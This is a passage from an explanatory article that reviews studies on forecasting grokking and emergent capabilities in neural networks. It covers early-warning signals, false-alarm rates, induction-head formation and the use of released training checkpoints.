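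With half the data in the training set, a map of the early oscillations resembled a map of the final accuracies. In one addition run, the network fitted its training data within 300 steps and generalized at about step 7,000, so a signal at step 400 would come about 6,600 steps before generalization. Irina Rish, one of the researchers, told Communications of the ACM that stopping runs without the oscillations could save time and compute.

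The evidence is limited, though. A resemblance between two maps doesn't show how often the signal would be wrong. High learning rates could also increase the oscillations without leading to grokking. For simplicity, Notsawo and colleagues count every run that generalizes as grokking, so the signal is about whether a network will generalize within 10,000 steps, with or without a delay. They leave tests on language and images to later work. Their result is compatible with Amir's theorem because the training and validation data came from the same table.

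*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* proposes the commutator defect, which measures how much the updated weights depend on the order in which the network sees two batches. In experiments on two tasks, translating simple commands into actions and tracking the depth of nested brackets, the defect rose before generalization in 26 of the 27 runs that grokked. Artificially increasing it made the networks generalize about 32% sooner on the first task and 50% sooner on the second, so it may be part of the cause. But every run used a weight decay of 1 to induce grokking, and only two of the 29 runs didn't grok, which is too few to estimate the rate of false alarms.

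*Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) focuses on false alarms and, unlike most of this literature, tests forecasts on new runs. In 466 grokking runs on modular arithmetic and MNIST, thresholds fitted to one kind of task didn't work on the other. The size of the weights helped forecast grokking in ordinary runs but not when an intervention held it fixed.

Prediction worked better in the language experiments. Howe trained 30 small transformers with identical settings on an artificial language and waited for induction heads to form. An attention head that attends to the previous token formed first, a median of 975 steps earlier. Howe then applied the prediction rule, unchanged, to ten runs of a wider model. Induction heads formed within the predicted 300-step interval in all ten runs, and in nine of ten runs on a new artificial language.

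Two further experiments showed the limits of the rule. In a language where the early head was useful for other reasons, the rule raised a false alarm in all ten runs that could never form induction heads. Adding a second condition, based on the model's behavior, removed the false alarms. Halving the learning rate more than doubled the warning time, so Howe replaced the fixed number of steps with a proportion, placing the warning about 84% of the way to the event. This version held in all five new runs.

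These results show how to test a forecast properly, including on runs where it predicts no change, but they don't show that language models grok, because induction heads form without a gap between training and test performance. Song and Ye's forecast that consistent grokking would disappear at larger primes was also a real prediction, but it covered only modular division. A stronger test would be to measure when small models memorize and generalize two-step facts, publish the model size at which a delay should begin, and only then train the larger models.

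### Cost, open checkpoints and missing runs

Some of these tests need little compute. Howe used a single RTX 3080, a consumer graphics card. Extending the experiment of Chen and colleagues to 1,000 passes would mean processing 75 billion tokens. By the usual estimate of six operations per parameter per token, that would take about 7 × 10¹⁹ operations, or a few days on one modern data-center chip. A university group could still repeat it with several model sizes, weight decays and random seeds.

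For larger models, researchers can use released checkpoints, such as those from Pythia, OLMo and OLMoE. If the order of the training data is also public, they can compare each checkpoint's loss on text it has already seen with its loss on text from later in the run, a comparison missing from the OLMoE study. If a gap between the two opened and later closed because the loss on unseen text fell, that would be the first direct evidence of grokking in pretraining. A gap that stayed near zero throughout would count against it.

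Most of these collections contain one run per configuration, so they can't show how much the timing varies by chance. In all five Pythia runs that Howe examined, induction heads appeared at the same checkpoint, after about 2.1 billion tokens. The checkpoints can also be far apart. OLMo 2 couldn't continue repeated sequences after 1 billion tokens but could after 21 billion, so the change could have happened anywhere in between.

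Counting published papers gives neither an upper nor a lower limit on how common grokking is, because the literature leaves out runs in two opposite ways. Grokking researchers usually start from settings where they expect a delay. For example, *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* uses only 50 training sequences for the bracket task to amplify the effect. Practitioners usually stop training when held-out performance stops improving, so they would miss any late recovery.

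Jeffares and van der Schaar suggest that journals and conferences give more credit to exploratory studies that map where an effect does and doesn't occur. Howe sets a useful example by listing eleven failed predictions and methods. One was a signal that at first gave 34,200 steps of warning before generalization, but it raised false alarms on new runs and turned out to be detecting mostly the experimenter's intervention.
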